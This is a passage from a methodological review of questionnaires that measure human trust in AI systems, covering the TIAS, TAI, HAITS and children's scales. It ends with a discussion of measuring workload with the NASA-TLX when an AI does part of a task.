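Scharowski and colleagues tested the TIAS alongside a newer questionnaire, the Trust Scale for the AI Context (TAI). Hoffman and colleagues put the TAI together from existing trust scales, including the TIAS, but published no evidence of its validity. It has eight items, such as "The outputs of the AI are very predictable", which people rate from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). Researchers reverse the score for "I am wary of the AI", the only reverse-worded item, and then average all eight scores.

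The 1,485 participants, all living in the United States, each watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for instance that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one claimed that 50 is more than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one approached a crossing, apparently without slowing down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in both questionnaires.

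The team first reported the results in a 2024 preprint and then in the 2025 paper, which tested a slightly different version of the TIAS. The table combines the two:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIAS, one factor, all 12 items | 0.887 | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| TIAS, two factors, without items 4 and 12 | 0.961 | 0.110 | 0.053 |
| TIAS, two factors, all 12 items | 0.952 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
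| TAI, one factor, all 8 items | 0.986 | 0.073 | 0.021 |

A one-factor model of the TIAS missed all three of the usual cut-offs for good fit. A two-factor model fitted much better, though its RMSEA was still well above 0.06, perhaps partly because the trust items load so strongly. A one-factor model fitted the TAI well.

In the preprint, Scharowski and colleagues advised dropping item 4, which loads on both factors, and item 12, which has little in common with the rest, but they kept all 12 items in the published paper. The fit indices give little reason to prefer either choice, since dropping the two items slightly improves the CFI but slightly worsens the RMSEA. In both versions, they firmly advise against adding all the items into one score.

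In separate analyses of each video, the ten-item TIAS fitted acceptably only for the failing chatbot. For the other three videos, its CFI was between 0.934 and 0.943 and its RMSEA was at least 0.109. The TAI had a CFI of at least 0.959 for every video, and its RMSEA was too high only for the good chatbot.

Both questionnaires easily separated good systems from bad ones. On the ten-item TIAS, trust averaged 4.53 for the good chatbot and 1.78 for the failing one, while distrust averaged 2.13 and 4.60. On the TAI's five-point scale, the averages were 3.55 and 1.73. The test was easy because the failing chatbot's mistakes were obvious. An AI assistant used at work is more likely to be nearly always right, with occasional errors that are hard to spot, and the questionnaires may be much less sensitive to differences that subtle.

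TAI scores also correlated at 0.93 with the average of the TIAS's trust items, so the two measure nearly the same thing. The TAI fits better partly because only one of its eight items is negative, which is too few to form a separate distrust factor.

### Stories about trustworthy and untrustworthy systems

McGrath and colleagues viewed the TIAS more favourably. They ran four experiments in 2023, the first of which was the one with stories about AI systems that had worked well or badly. Two varied the system's performance, and the other two varied its integrity, meaning whether it acted fairly and in the user's interests. For example, an assistant that recommended phone plans either ranked them by quality or put paying companies first without telling the user.

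The table gives the effect of a trustworthy story compared with an untrustworthy one as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 a large effect.

| Study | People | What the stories varied | Effect on the 12-item TIAS | Effect on the short form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | Performance | 1.6 (car), 1.9 (phone-plan assistant), 1.9 (medical app) | – |
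| 2 | 270 | Integrity | 1.6 (car), 2.5 (phone-plan assistant), 1.5 (flight-booking app) | – |
| 3 | 182 | Performance | 1.6 (phone-plan assistant) | 2.1 |
| 4 | 180 | Integrity | 1.8 (phone-plan assistant) | 1.9 |

These effects are huge, but the stories left little room for doubt, much like the videos.

McGrath and colleagues also asked people whether they would follow the system's recommendations. In the first study, age, gender, education, general propensity to trust and the version of the story together explained 35–64% of the variation in these intentions, depending on the system. Adding the TIAS score raised this to 73–88%. In the second study, adding it raised the range from 32–54% to 70–80%.

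That is strong evidence that TIAS scores correlate with stated intentions, but weaker evidence that the scale predicts anything else. Someone who has just rated "I can trust the system" highly will probably also agree with "I would follow the system's recommendation", because the two statements are close in meaning and refer to the same imaginary situation. McGrath and colleagues call for studies of real behaviour.

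Contrary to their expectations, how readily people trust other people had little to do with how much they trusted the AI. In the first study, none of the correlations was significant. Jian and colleagues had found that people describe trust in humans and trust in machines in much the same words, but that doesn't mean someone who readily trusts one will trust the other.

### Three items instead of twelve

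Twelve questions are too many for a researcher who wants to ask about trust every few minutes. McGrath and colleagues therefore looked for the best items in the answers from their first two studies. They compared how well each item correlated with the rest of the scale, what happened to alpha and to the average correlation between items when they left it out, and how well it correlated with intentions to use the system. Three items came out on top most often, and these form the S-TIAS:

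- I am confident in the AI assistant.
- The AI assistant is reliable.
- I can trust the AI assistant.

People rate them from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. There is nothing to flip.

In studies 3 and 4, half the participants answered the full scale and half the short one. The short form separated the good and bad stories at least as well as the full scale. Together with the other predictors, it explained 85% and 88% of the variation in intentions, compared with 80% and 76% for the full scale. However, its three items were chosen partly because they correlated highly with these same intentions, which gave the short form an advantage in this comparison.

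The S-TIAS had an alpha of 0.97 in both studies. For three items, the standard formula for alpha turns this into an average correlation of about 0.92:

**r = 0.97 / (3 − 2 × 0.97) = 0.92**

The full scale's alpha of 0.95 implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.61. Items that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variation, so a person's answer to one largely predicts their answers to the other two. Some of this agreement comes from the design, since everyone who read the bad story gave low ratings to all three items. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the average correlation among people who read the same story would be a little over 0.8. That is still very high, so asking all three questions adds little information beyond asking one.

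None of the three items is about integrity. "The AI assistant has integrity" was not selected, and neither were the items on deception and underhandedness. McGrath and colleagues suggest that people mainly judge an AI by its performance. The selection method may also have contributed, because it favors items that resemble most of the others. Most TIAS items are positive statements, and several of these are about whether the system works.

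The short form still detected the difference in integrity in study 4. But in the story with hidden sponsorship, the user also ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary. The lower S-TIAS scores show that people trusted this assistant less, but not whether that was because it was dishonest, because its advice was poor, or both.

Scores from the full TIAS and the S-TIAS are not interchangeable either. After the story about a poor phone plan, the full TIAS averaged 3.45 and the S-TIAS 2.66. One likely reason is that people who find an assistant unreliable still hesitate to call it deceptive or harmful. Their low ratings on those items raise the full TIAS score once the researcher reverses them.

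### Two attitudes, or two kinds of statement?

McGrath and colleagues found two factors in the full TIAS as well, and again the item on wariness loaded on both. Earlier studies had reported the same structure. In 2008, Spain, Bustamante and Bliss found that two related factors best fitted the TIAS answers of 60 students who had worked with an automated aid. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) found two factors in 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with an automated agent to spot targets in military simulations. With the negative items reverse-scored, the factors correlated at 0.56, or at 0.69 when each person counted only once.

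So the pattern is not in doubt. One explanation is that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues draw on theories of trust between people, in which people who trust set bad outcomes aside and take a risk, while people who distrust dwell on bad outcomes and protect themselves. A new user may neither trust nor distrust a system, while someone who knows it well may do both, depending on the task. On this view, low trust can simply mean that a person has no reason to trust the system yet.

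They also cite emotions as evidence that distrust is not simply the opposite of trust. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings during the videos and at −0.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −0.17 with positive feelings and at 0.46 with negative ones. If the two were opposites, their correlations should be the same size with the signs reversed.

The split may also come from mixing positive and negative statements. Some people misread negative items or don't notice the change in direction, while others tend to pick high numbers whatever the statement. Both patterns make negative items correlate with one another more than the construct alone would explain, so factor analysis finds a second factor. Scharowski and colleagues note that this has happened with questionnaires on usability and on the look of websites. Researchers saw no theoretical reason to treat the second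 factor as a separate quality in those cases, but Scharowski and colleagues argue that there is one for trust.

That argument shows that two attitudes are plausible, but not that the TIAS measures them. The evidence from emotions has the same weakness. The positive correlations are stronger than the negative ones, but a habit of picking high numbers would produce this pattern too, by pushing all four correlations upwards.

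The positive and negative items also cover different subjects. Most of the negative items concern deceit, suspicion and harm, while several of the positive ones concern whether the system works. An honest but useless chatbot should score low on both "The system is deceptive" and "The system is reliable", so the two statements are not opposites. The negative items may therefore measure perceived bad intentions, and the positive items mostly perceived competence.

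Trust and distrust may look more like opposites when the items measuring them concern the same thing. In the 2025 paper, the two correlated at −0.70, but that figure combines good and failing systems, which pushed the scores in opposite directions. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Kopka and colleagues, whose trust and distrust items are all about following one piece of health advice, found −0.79 without any such contrast between good and bad systems. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and tasks, and because ratings of the failing systems were so close to the bottom of the trust scale that they had little room to vary.

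### What could tell the explanations apart?

More factor analyses of the same 12 items will not show whether distrust is the opposite of trust. Every distrust item is also negatively worded, so a "distrust" factor and a "negative wording" factor would contain exactly the same items, and the analysis could not distinguish them. The negative items also appear together at the top of the original form.

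A better design would express each attitude in both directions:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | I can trust the AI | I cannot trust the AI |
| Distrust | I am suspicious of the AI | I am not suspicious of the AI |

With several statements of each kind, researchers could tell from the answers which explanation is right. If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, the statements in each row should form a group. If the split comes from mixing favourable and unfavourable statements, "I can trust the AI" should group with "I am not suspicious of the AI", and the other two should form the second group. If people have trouble with the word "not", the statements in each column should form a group. None of the studies above used such a set.

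Another approach is to change one attitude and see whether the other changes too. The videos changed both at once. A better test would use a chatbot that is excellent at one task and unreliable at another. If trust and distrust are separate, people should rate it high on both. They should also rate a chatbot they have barely seen low on both. Scharowski and colleagues suggest studying behaviour as well, to see whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does.

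The idea that the items differ in subject matter would be easier to check. McGrath and colleagues used the same phone-plan assistant in stories about performance and about integrity. If the negative items are about bad intentions, hidden sponsorship should have affected answers to them more than poor phone reception did. The paper reports only the combined scores, but the data are public.

In one study by Wright and colleagues, 20 people worked with four versions of an agent and also rated how reliable it was. Trust scores followed perceived reliability in all four versions, but distrust scores clearly did so in only one. This could be because trust and distrust are separate attitudes, but it could equally be because the distrust items are about the agent's intentions, which have little to do with how often it makes mistakes. With only 20 people, the difference could also be due to chance.

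In the same study, splitting the score made an effect harder to detect. With a single score, trust was significantly lower when people had to fill in the agent's missing reasoning themselves than when the agent supplied it. With separate trust and distrust scores, the drop in trust narrowly missed significance, and the rise in distrust was not significant either. When both sets of items shift a little in the expected direction, a combined score can detect a change that neither set shows clearly alone.

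How researchers clean their data can also favour the view that distrust is the opposite of trust. Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires as contradictory if the same number appeared in at least three of the first five answers and at least four of the last seven. This rule removes people who click without reading, but also anyone who thoughtfully gave a 5 to both trust and distrust, and such people are the best evidence that the two attitudes can coexist.

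The order of the items may also affect the ratings. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original TIAS, which at least 100 reports had used unaltered, leads to overly positive ratings. One possible cause is that it opens with five questions about deceit and harm, after which an ordinary system may look rather good. The bias matters little when a study compares two systems on the same form, because it should affect both, but it matters more when someone takes an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that people trust a system. Showing the items in random order would spread out any effect of their position, but would not remove an effect of their wording.

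### Why the two teams give different advice

McGrath and colleagues conclude that the full TIAS, averaged into one score, is a valid measure of trust in AI. Scharowski and colleagues say that nobody should use it that way. Yet the two groups' data look similar. In McGrath and colleagues' second study, a two-factor model had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09, slightly better than the fit Scharowski and colleagues found.

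The teams judge a score by different standards. Scharowski and colleagues want it to match the structure of the answers, which a single average does not. They also think it is good when people actively distrust a bad system, and they want to detect this distrust, which a single average hides. McGrath and colleagues mainly test whether the score changes when a system becomes less trustworthy and whether it predicts what people intend to do. A single average passes both tests easily, because a clearly bad system lowers trust and raises distrust at the same time.

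McGrath and colleagues also defend the single score by arguing that the scale's high alpha suggests its items measure a similar construct. This is the weakest part of their case, because alpha can be high even when a scale has two factors. They compared two versions of the two-factor model but report no test of a one-factor model, which fitted badly in the other team's data. They consider that both factors might belong to a broader attitude of trust, in which case a single score would make sense. Fit indices cannot show whether this is so, because with only two factors, a model that includes the broader attitude fits exactly as well as one in which the two factors are merely correlated.

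If a study compares a clearly better system with a clearly worse one, both methods will probably give the same answer. The single score is riskier when a change could affect the two sets of items differently. For example, a warning that an AI makes mistakes might make people more suspicious without making them think it works less well. The S-TIAS and the TAI avoid mixing the two, but neither measures distrust separately.

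Researchers who use all 12 items can report separate trust and distrust averages without collecting more data. Readers who prefer a single score can calculate it by reverse-scoring the distrust average and giving it five-twelfths of the weight, but they can't recover the two averages from a single score.

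## Do chatbots and generative AI need trust scales of their own?

The items in the TIAS and the S-TIAS date from 2000, long before people discussed their worries with chatbots. Several teams have since built new scales because they think conversation encourages a kind of trust that these items do not measure.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, make the fullest case for separate scales. They distinguish instrumental trust, which is based on a system's abilities, from relational trust, which develops through social contact. In their view, every exchange with ChatGPT involves both, because users judge whether the answer is accurate and whether the system seems attentive. Good answers can make users more willing to chat, but feeling misunderstood can damage relational trust even if the answers stay good.

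Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, found something similar among 24 people who often used generative AI for emotional support. Diaries, chat transcripts and interviews suggested that trust grew with familiarity, more personal replies and a sense of control over the conversation. The AI's positive, personalised language seemed to build trust but also to make people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine. The S-TIAS would not detect any of these effects.

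However, older scales also covered more than function. The TIAS has items on integrity and deceit, and Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire has a section on personal attachment. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses a 2023 scale that separates "functionality trust" from "human-like trust", with items on whether an AI cares about people's well-being. Sun and colleagues' claim that their scale is the first to combine feelings and function is therefore too strong.

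### The Human-AI Trust Scale

Sun and colleagues built the Human-AI Trust Scale (HAITS) mostly from existing items, taking 63 from the TIAS, the TAI and four other questionnaires. These included three items on attachment to technology, written for social robots, and items on emotional trust from a 1982 questionnaire about trust between people. The researchers added only nine items from twelve interviews and two focus groups, because most of what participants said fitted items already in the pool. So people's trust in generative AI may be less new than has been argued, although some of the matching items came from questionnaires about human relationships.

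Between November 2024 and April 2025, the team ran two surveys in China and the United States. In the first, 1,546 people rated all 72 items. The team dropped items that loaded weakly or on several factors, which left 54. It then removed items with similar meanings until 22 remained, because it had decided in advance to keep about a third of the pool. The second survey tested the 22-item version on another 1,426 people.

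| Subscale | Items | Examples | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend"; "I feel that the AI is a part of me" | 0.94 |
| Competence trust | 6 | "The AI is reliable"; "I think that AI performs its role very well" | 0.86 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | Whether people feel they could "talk freely" to an AI and that it would be glad to listen | 0.81 |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive"; "It is risky to interact with AI" | 0.89 |

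The four-factor model met all the usual cut-offs in the second sample, with a CFI of 0.956, an RMSEA of 0.055 and an SRMR of 0.045. This is fairly strong evidence for the structure, because the team tested it on new participants. Affective and competence trust correlated at 0.59, so they are related but clearly distinct.

Some of the published reliability figures are wrong, though. For benevolence and integrity, the paper reports an omega of 0.97, but the standard formula gives 0.81 from the published loadings. Calculating omega for all 22 items at once gives the reported figure. The omegas for competence and risk are wrong for the same reason, since each includes the items listed above it in the results table as well as its own. The correct values are still good (0.87 and 0.89). The mistake matters more for the average variance extracted (AVE), the average share of an item's variation that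 its factor explains. Researchers usually want an AVE of at least 0.50, but for benevolence and integrity it is 0.46 rather than the reported 0.59.

That subscale also has the oddest items. One is about whether the AI (called "he/she" in the item) would avoid criticising the user in front of other people. Someone might agree because they think the AI is kind, or because they know a chatbot has no way to criticise them in front of others. Another is about whether the AI would keep a secret, which depends on how a company handles its data. Sun and colleagues interpret the subscale as trust in institutions, but none of its items mentions the company behind the AI or any rule or safeguard.

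Four of the five items in the perceived risk subscale are distrust items from the TIAS, so "perceived risk" in one study and "distrust" in another may be almost the same measure.

### Six kinds of user

Sun and colleagues then used latent profile analysis, which groups people whose scores follow a similar pattern. They settled on six profiles:

| Profile | Share of people | Affective trust | Competence trust | Benevolence and integrity | Perceived risk |
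|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Spectrum Low-Risk Trusters | 53.7% | High | High | High | Low |
| Moderate Trusters | 24.7% | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Uncertain Distrusters | 7.4% | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Rational Trusters | 6.0% | Low | High | High | Low |
| Full-Spectrum Distrusters | 4.6% | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Full-Spectrum High-Risk Trusters | 3.7% | High | High | High | High |

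The first sample produced similar profiles, which suggests they are not a fluke. But the choice of six profiles was partly a judgement, because one common measure of fit kept improving with seven and eight.

About 83% of people belong to the three profiles that range from trust through moderate trust to distrust. For them, a single score would lose little information. The case for separate scores depends on the other 17%, especially the Rational Trusters, who have confidence in an AI without feeling close to it. Suppose one of them scores 1 out of 7 on every affective item and 6 on every other item, once the risk items are reversed. Their average over all 22 items would be 4.6, the same as someone who is lukewarm about everything.

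Sun and colleagues conclude from the High-Risk Trusters that trust and distrust can coexist, but a habit of agreeing with every statement would produce the same profile.

### Scales for medical AI, emotional support and children

The HAITS covers generative AI in general. Three other recent scales have a narrower focus.

*Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) presents a trust scale intended for people without technical expertise. Its 16 items cover eight topics, with two items each: understandability, technical competence, reliability, helpfulness, personal attachment, user autonomy, faith, and the credibility of the institution behind the system. The researchers recruited 300 people online, who watched a two-minute video about a medical AI, such as an app that checks for skin cancer, and then rated it.

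The eight-factor model fitted very well (CFI of 0.987, RMSEA of 0.046), but several factors were hard to tell apart. Reliability and helpfulness, for example, correlated at 0.94. People who have only seen a video probably can't distinguish a reliable app from a helpful one, so the scale might separate these qualities better if respondents had used the app.

In a second survey, Larasati and colleagues also tested whether the items predicted a single rating of trust. Only three of the 16 made a significant contribution, and they concluded that the scale's predictive validity was unsupported. But this was a poor test. When items overlap as much as these do, a regression can't reliably separate their contributions, so useful items can fail to reach significance. The trust rating also came from the same survey as the items, so the test didn't show whether they predict a later outcome.

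*Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* (Briones-Llamoctanta, Garnique Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) focuses entirely on feelings. The scale's 24 items are meant to measure four things: whether the AI seems sincere, makes users feel accepted, and recognises their emotions, and whether users feel a bond with it. The participants were 605 students at one Peruvian university. Only 13% used AI mainly for emotional support, and 3% said they never used it at all.

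The evidence for four separate parts is weak. Parallel analysis suggested two factors, and when the team examined a three-factor solution, recognising emotions and feeling a bond merged into one. The team still tested their original four-factor model on the other students, where it fitted reasonably well (CFI of 0.944, RMSEA of 0.073). They compared it with a one-factor model but report no test of two or three factors. The two merged parts had an estimated correlation of 0.951 after correction for measurement error, so they are almost impossible to separate.

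The main problem for children is language. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that most trust scales were designed for adults. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) first adapted an adult questionnaire on the general tendency to trust technology and gave it to 289 children aged 9 to 11 at an Italian school. The adapted version had an alpha of only 0.60, and the children struggled with abstract statements such as "My tendency to trust computers is high".

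The team then developed the K-AI Trust questionnaire, which uses direct questions like "Would you rely on a computer to help you?" They tried an early version with 85 of the children, who had just asked ChatGPT (running OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o) some maths questions aloud. They tested the final version with 85 children from the same school, many of whom had also answered the early one.

The results were poor. After the team dropped two of the nine questions, a one-factor model had a CFI of 0.84 and an RMSEA of 0.13, and the AVE was only 0.30. Scores were not clearly related to the children's general tendency to trust technology (a correlation of −0.14). Ragone and colleagues take the lack of a clear relationship as evidence that the K-AI measures a distinct kind of trust that comes from using an AI. But it could also mean that one or both questionnaires measure trust badly.

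Some of the questions support the second explanation. Children have just used one AI, but they rate whether "smart systems like Alexa or platforms like TikTok" are safe. Another question is whether they would trust intelligent systems more if they knew how the systems worked. A child who already trusts AI completely and a child who never will could both answer no.

| Scale | People in the main test | What they rated | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
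|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAITS | 1,426 adults in China and the US | Generative AI in general | Good fit in a new sample | Mixes trust with closeness |
| 16-item scale | 300 adults recruited online | A medical AI seen in a video | Very good fit | Overlapping topics |
| CEIA | 355 students in Peru | AI as an emotional partner | Reasonable fit in a separate half of the sample | Four parts that barely differ |
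| K-AI | 85 children in Italy | Intelligent systems, after using one | Child-friendly wording | Poor fit |

### Is feeling close to an AI a form of trust?

"AI is my close friend" does not fit Lee and See's definition of trust, because it expresses no expectation of help when something is at stake. People can love a friend who is always late without relying on that friend for a lift to the airport, and they can trust a surgeon they have never met.

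Only two of the six affective items in the HAITS come close to that definition. They cover whether AI is good at emotional support and whether the user's needs matter to it. Three more describe closeness, and the last, "I like using AI for chatting to relax", describes a pastime. Trust can have an emotional side without friendship. In the TAIGHA, for example, people rate how comfortable they feel about following an AI's advice.

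Ordinary people may also separate trust from attachment. While developing their scale, Larasati and colleagues asked 53 people to rate the importance of 18 statements about a medical AI. A statement about feeling a loss if the app became unavailable was rated lowest, with a median of 3 out of 7, while most others had medians of 6 or 7. The final scale still includes a similar item, but it combines the sense of loss with liking the system, so someone who likes an app but wouldn't miss it has no good way to answer.

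HAITS scores also correlated at 0.38 with people's answers to a single question about how addicted to AI they felt. Sun and colleagues count this as evidence of validity, because it links the scale to how people engage with AI. But a designer who uses the HAITS to make a chatbot more trustworthy could make it more habit-forming and mistake the higher score for success.

The correlation means that the two scores share about 14% of their variation, which doesn't show that the HAITS measures addiction. Heavy use could explain some of the overlap, since people who use AI a lot may both trust it more and feel more addicted to it. Lonelier people also had lower HAITS scores (a correlation of −0.31), which is evidence against the idea that the scale mainly measures lonely people's dependence on chatbots.

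Defenders of relational trust can reply that feelings are part of why people use these systems. Sun and colleagues report that frequency of use and the importance of AI in people's lives were more strongly related to affective trust than to competence trust. People who used AI more often for emotional support also had higher odds of being Low-Risk Trusters rather than Moderate Trusters. Researchers who measured only competence would miss much of this.

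I think this is a good reason to measure closeness, but not to call it trust. Boredom and habit also lead people to use chatbots, and I wouldn't count them as part of trust. The survey also can't establish that closeness leads to use, since frequent use could make people feel close to a chatbot.

A better defence is based on what the user wants and risks. Someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce wants comfort and risks being hurt or exposed, so believing that the AI will respond with care fits Lee and See's definition of trust well. This defence covers items about confiding in an AI, but not "I feel that the AI is a part of me".

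Researchers could help settle the matter with an experiment in which people use a chatbot for several weeks and some are then told that it had passed on private conversations. Trust should fall sharply, while attachment might last longer, as it often does between people. If scores on the affective items barely changed while people stopped confiding in the chatbot, those items would be measuring something other than trust. For ethical reasons, the researchers would have to invent the breach and tell participants so afterwards.

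### The cost of having so many scales

Larasati and colleagues say that trust research has no common measure and that this prevents meaningful comparison, but their solution was to add another scale. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* also introduces one, the PT-LLM-8 for large language models, and Briones-Llamoctanta and colleagues mention another, which covers benevolence, competence and reciprocity.

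Other researchers also report results about "trust", but they choose their own mix of qualities to measure. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) covers seven, including human-likeness, ease of use and reputation. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) uses five ratings of an answer, including its accuracy and completeness.

If a company makes its chatbot friendlier but no more accurate, a team using the HAITS might find that trust rose, while a team using ratings of accuracy and completeness might find no change. A review could then report that the evidence on friendliness is mixed, even though the two results don't conflict.

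Developing new scales also takes effort that could go into testing old ones. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on trust in robots, found that only 20.6% of studies used validated tools. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) builds on an existing questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, by proposing ranges for what counts as a high or low score.

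A new scale is most justified when people can't understand the old one, as with children, although the K-AI still needs work. For adults who use chatbots, a short set of items on closeness, scored separately from an established trust scale, would capture what is new and keep the trust scores comparable. Scale developers could then check whether closeness predicts anything that ordinary trust scores miss, such as how much people confide in an AI. None of the four teams compared its scale with an established measure of trust in a particular system, so nobody knows how scores on the new scales would translate into TIAS scores.

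## How is mental workload measured when an AI does part of the work?

Nearly all workload researchers use the same scale, the NASA-TLX, whereas trust researchers have dozens. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) searched papers published from 2011 to 2020 at CHI, a major conference on how people interact with computers. Of the 270 papers that measured mental workload, 268 used the NASA-TLX.

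Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in the 1980s to assess pilots' workload. The questionnaire asks people about a task they have just done. When an AI has done part of that task, some of the questions become hard to answer, and the meaning of a low score is less clear.

### Six ratings and 15 choices

People rate six items on a line from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. For each of the 15 possible pairs of items, they also choose the one that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5.

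The table shows one hypothetical person's answers. The questions are shortened from the wording in the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*.

| Item | Question | Ends of the line | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and remembering did the task take? | Low to high | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work to reach your level of performance? | Low to high | 60 | 4 | 240 |
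| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged did you feel? | Low to high | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | How successful were you in reaching the task's goals? | Good to poor | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | Low to high | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did the task take? | Low to high | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 230 | 15 | 790 |

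**Weighted score = 790 / 15 = 52.7**

**Unweighted score = 230 / 6 = 38.3**

The weighted score is higher here because this person gave the highest ratings to the items they chose most often. Many researchers now skip the 15 choices and use the unweighted score, called the Raw TLX. Readers need to know which score a study used, but papers often omit this. In a random sample of 75 CHI papers, Babaei and colleagues found 14 that reported using the Raw TLX and two that reported using the weighted version.

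The performance item is easy to get wrong because it runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, so that a high number adds to the workload, as it does for the other items. The rating of 30 means that the task went fairly well. If this person had overlooked the labels and marked 70 to mean "quite successful", the unweighted score would have risen from 38.3 to 45.0. In *Tipping the Scales*, a dissertation on the layout of the form, Taylor (2026) found that the reversed labels cause confusion and wrong answers. Researchers can introduce the same error into every response by reversing the item before scoring, as they would with a reverse-worded item on a trust scale.

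A workload score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers by Hertzum, in which scores averaged 42, and a review by Grier, in which scores ranged from about 6 to 89. Grier also found that two groups of people who had only waited still scored 12 and 15.

### Are the weights worth the trouble?

The weights are meant to reflect what made a particular task taxing, but the method limits which weights people can give. In *Weight watchers*, Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) point out that nobody can call two items equally important. Anyone who answers all 15 pairs consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, so one item drops out of the score and the top item always counts for a third. If someone finds five items equally important and the sixth slightly less so, the sixth still gets a weight of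 zero.

One alternative they suggest is Swing weighting, in which people give 100 points to the most important item and up to 100 to each of the others. Suppose the person in the example gives mental demand 100 points and every other item 20. Mental demand then makes up half of the total weight, which the original method doesn't allow, and the workload score is 51.0.

Babaei and colleagues prefer to leave out the weights because earlier research found that the questionnaire works about as well without them. Virtanen and colleagues accept this only if researchers already know that the six items matter about equally for the task. A plain average still weights the items, giving each one-sixth of the total.

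That choice is questionable for office work with an AI assistant, where physical demand is nearly always low. In the example, leaving out physical demand would raise the unweighted score from 38.3 to 44.0. Including the item matters little when a study compares two assistants, because it lowers both scores by a similar amount, but it makes a single score harder to interpret. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) examines the same issue for pilots in simulators, where some of the six items may be less relevant.

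The weighting step also adds to respondents' workload. In an online survey, *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) found that the full version was slightly more taxing to fill in than a shortened one. People's frustration with the procedure mattered more than the extra minutes.

### Workload and cognitive load

Some researchers measure workload with a single question. Fred Paas introduced a nine-point mental-effort rating in 1992, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) words it as "How much mental effort did those problems require?" A single rating takes seconds, so researchers can repeat it often. But there are no other items to offset a careless answer, and researchers can't estimate reliability from how consistently people answer related items.

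Paas's rating comes from research on cognitive load, which is related to workload. Workload research began with people operating machines and studies how taxing a task is for them. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, is about how learning uses up a person's limited mental capacity. Singh and colleagues tested ContextBuddy with a questionnaire by Klepsch and colleagues that separates the theory's three kinds of load: **intrinsic** (from the material itself), **extraneous** (from its presentation) and **germane** (from the effort to understand it).

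Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain compound interest. The formula imposes intrinsic load, and three paragraphs of padding before it impose extraneous load. Working out why a debt grows faster every year is germane load. A designer would want to remove the padding but still have the student do that reasoning. The NASA-TLX can't separate extraneous from germane load, because both could raise the ratings of mental demand and effort. For cognitive load, Babaei and colleagues instead recommend Paas's rating, the questionnaire by Klepsch and colleagues, or the ten-item one Leppink and colleagues published in 2013.

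It is unclear whether there are three distinct kinds of cognitive load. Kosch, Karolus and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction*, note that some psychologists consider intrinsic and germane load identical. If they are right, researchers who report separate scores for the two are measuring the same thing twice.

Researchers also disagree about whether to distinguish "cognitive load" from "mental workload". Kosch and colleagues use the terms as synonyms because researchers in their field already do. Babaei and colleagues object that the two concepts come from different theories and that nobody has shown them to be the same. The distinction matters when an AI helps with a task. Less effort is good for someone who only wants to finish a tax form, but for someone who wants to learn how to fill it in, whether it helps depends on which kind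 of effort the AI removed.

### Does the score rise when a task gets harder?

Babaei and colleagues also tested the NASA-TLX in an experiment with 98 people, who typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up one after another, and people pressed the bar when the group they needed was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Workload scores averaged 52 for the easy version and 48 for the hard one, though the hard version should have scored higher. The difference could easily be due to chance.

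These similar ratings are weaker evidence against the questionnaire than they seem, because the two versions may have been about equally demanding. To check that the hard version was harder, the researchers counted how many steps of the changing display people needed per character. People averaged 5.6 steps in the easy version and 11.8 in the hard one. But each step took half as long in the hard version, so people needed about the same time per character in both (roughly 5.6 and 5.9 seconds).

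Each person also tried only one speed, so they had nothing to compare it with. Only 100 of the 188 people who started the experiment finished it. If more people gave up on the hard version, those who stayed may have been the ones who coped well with it.

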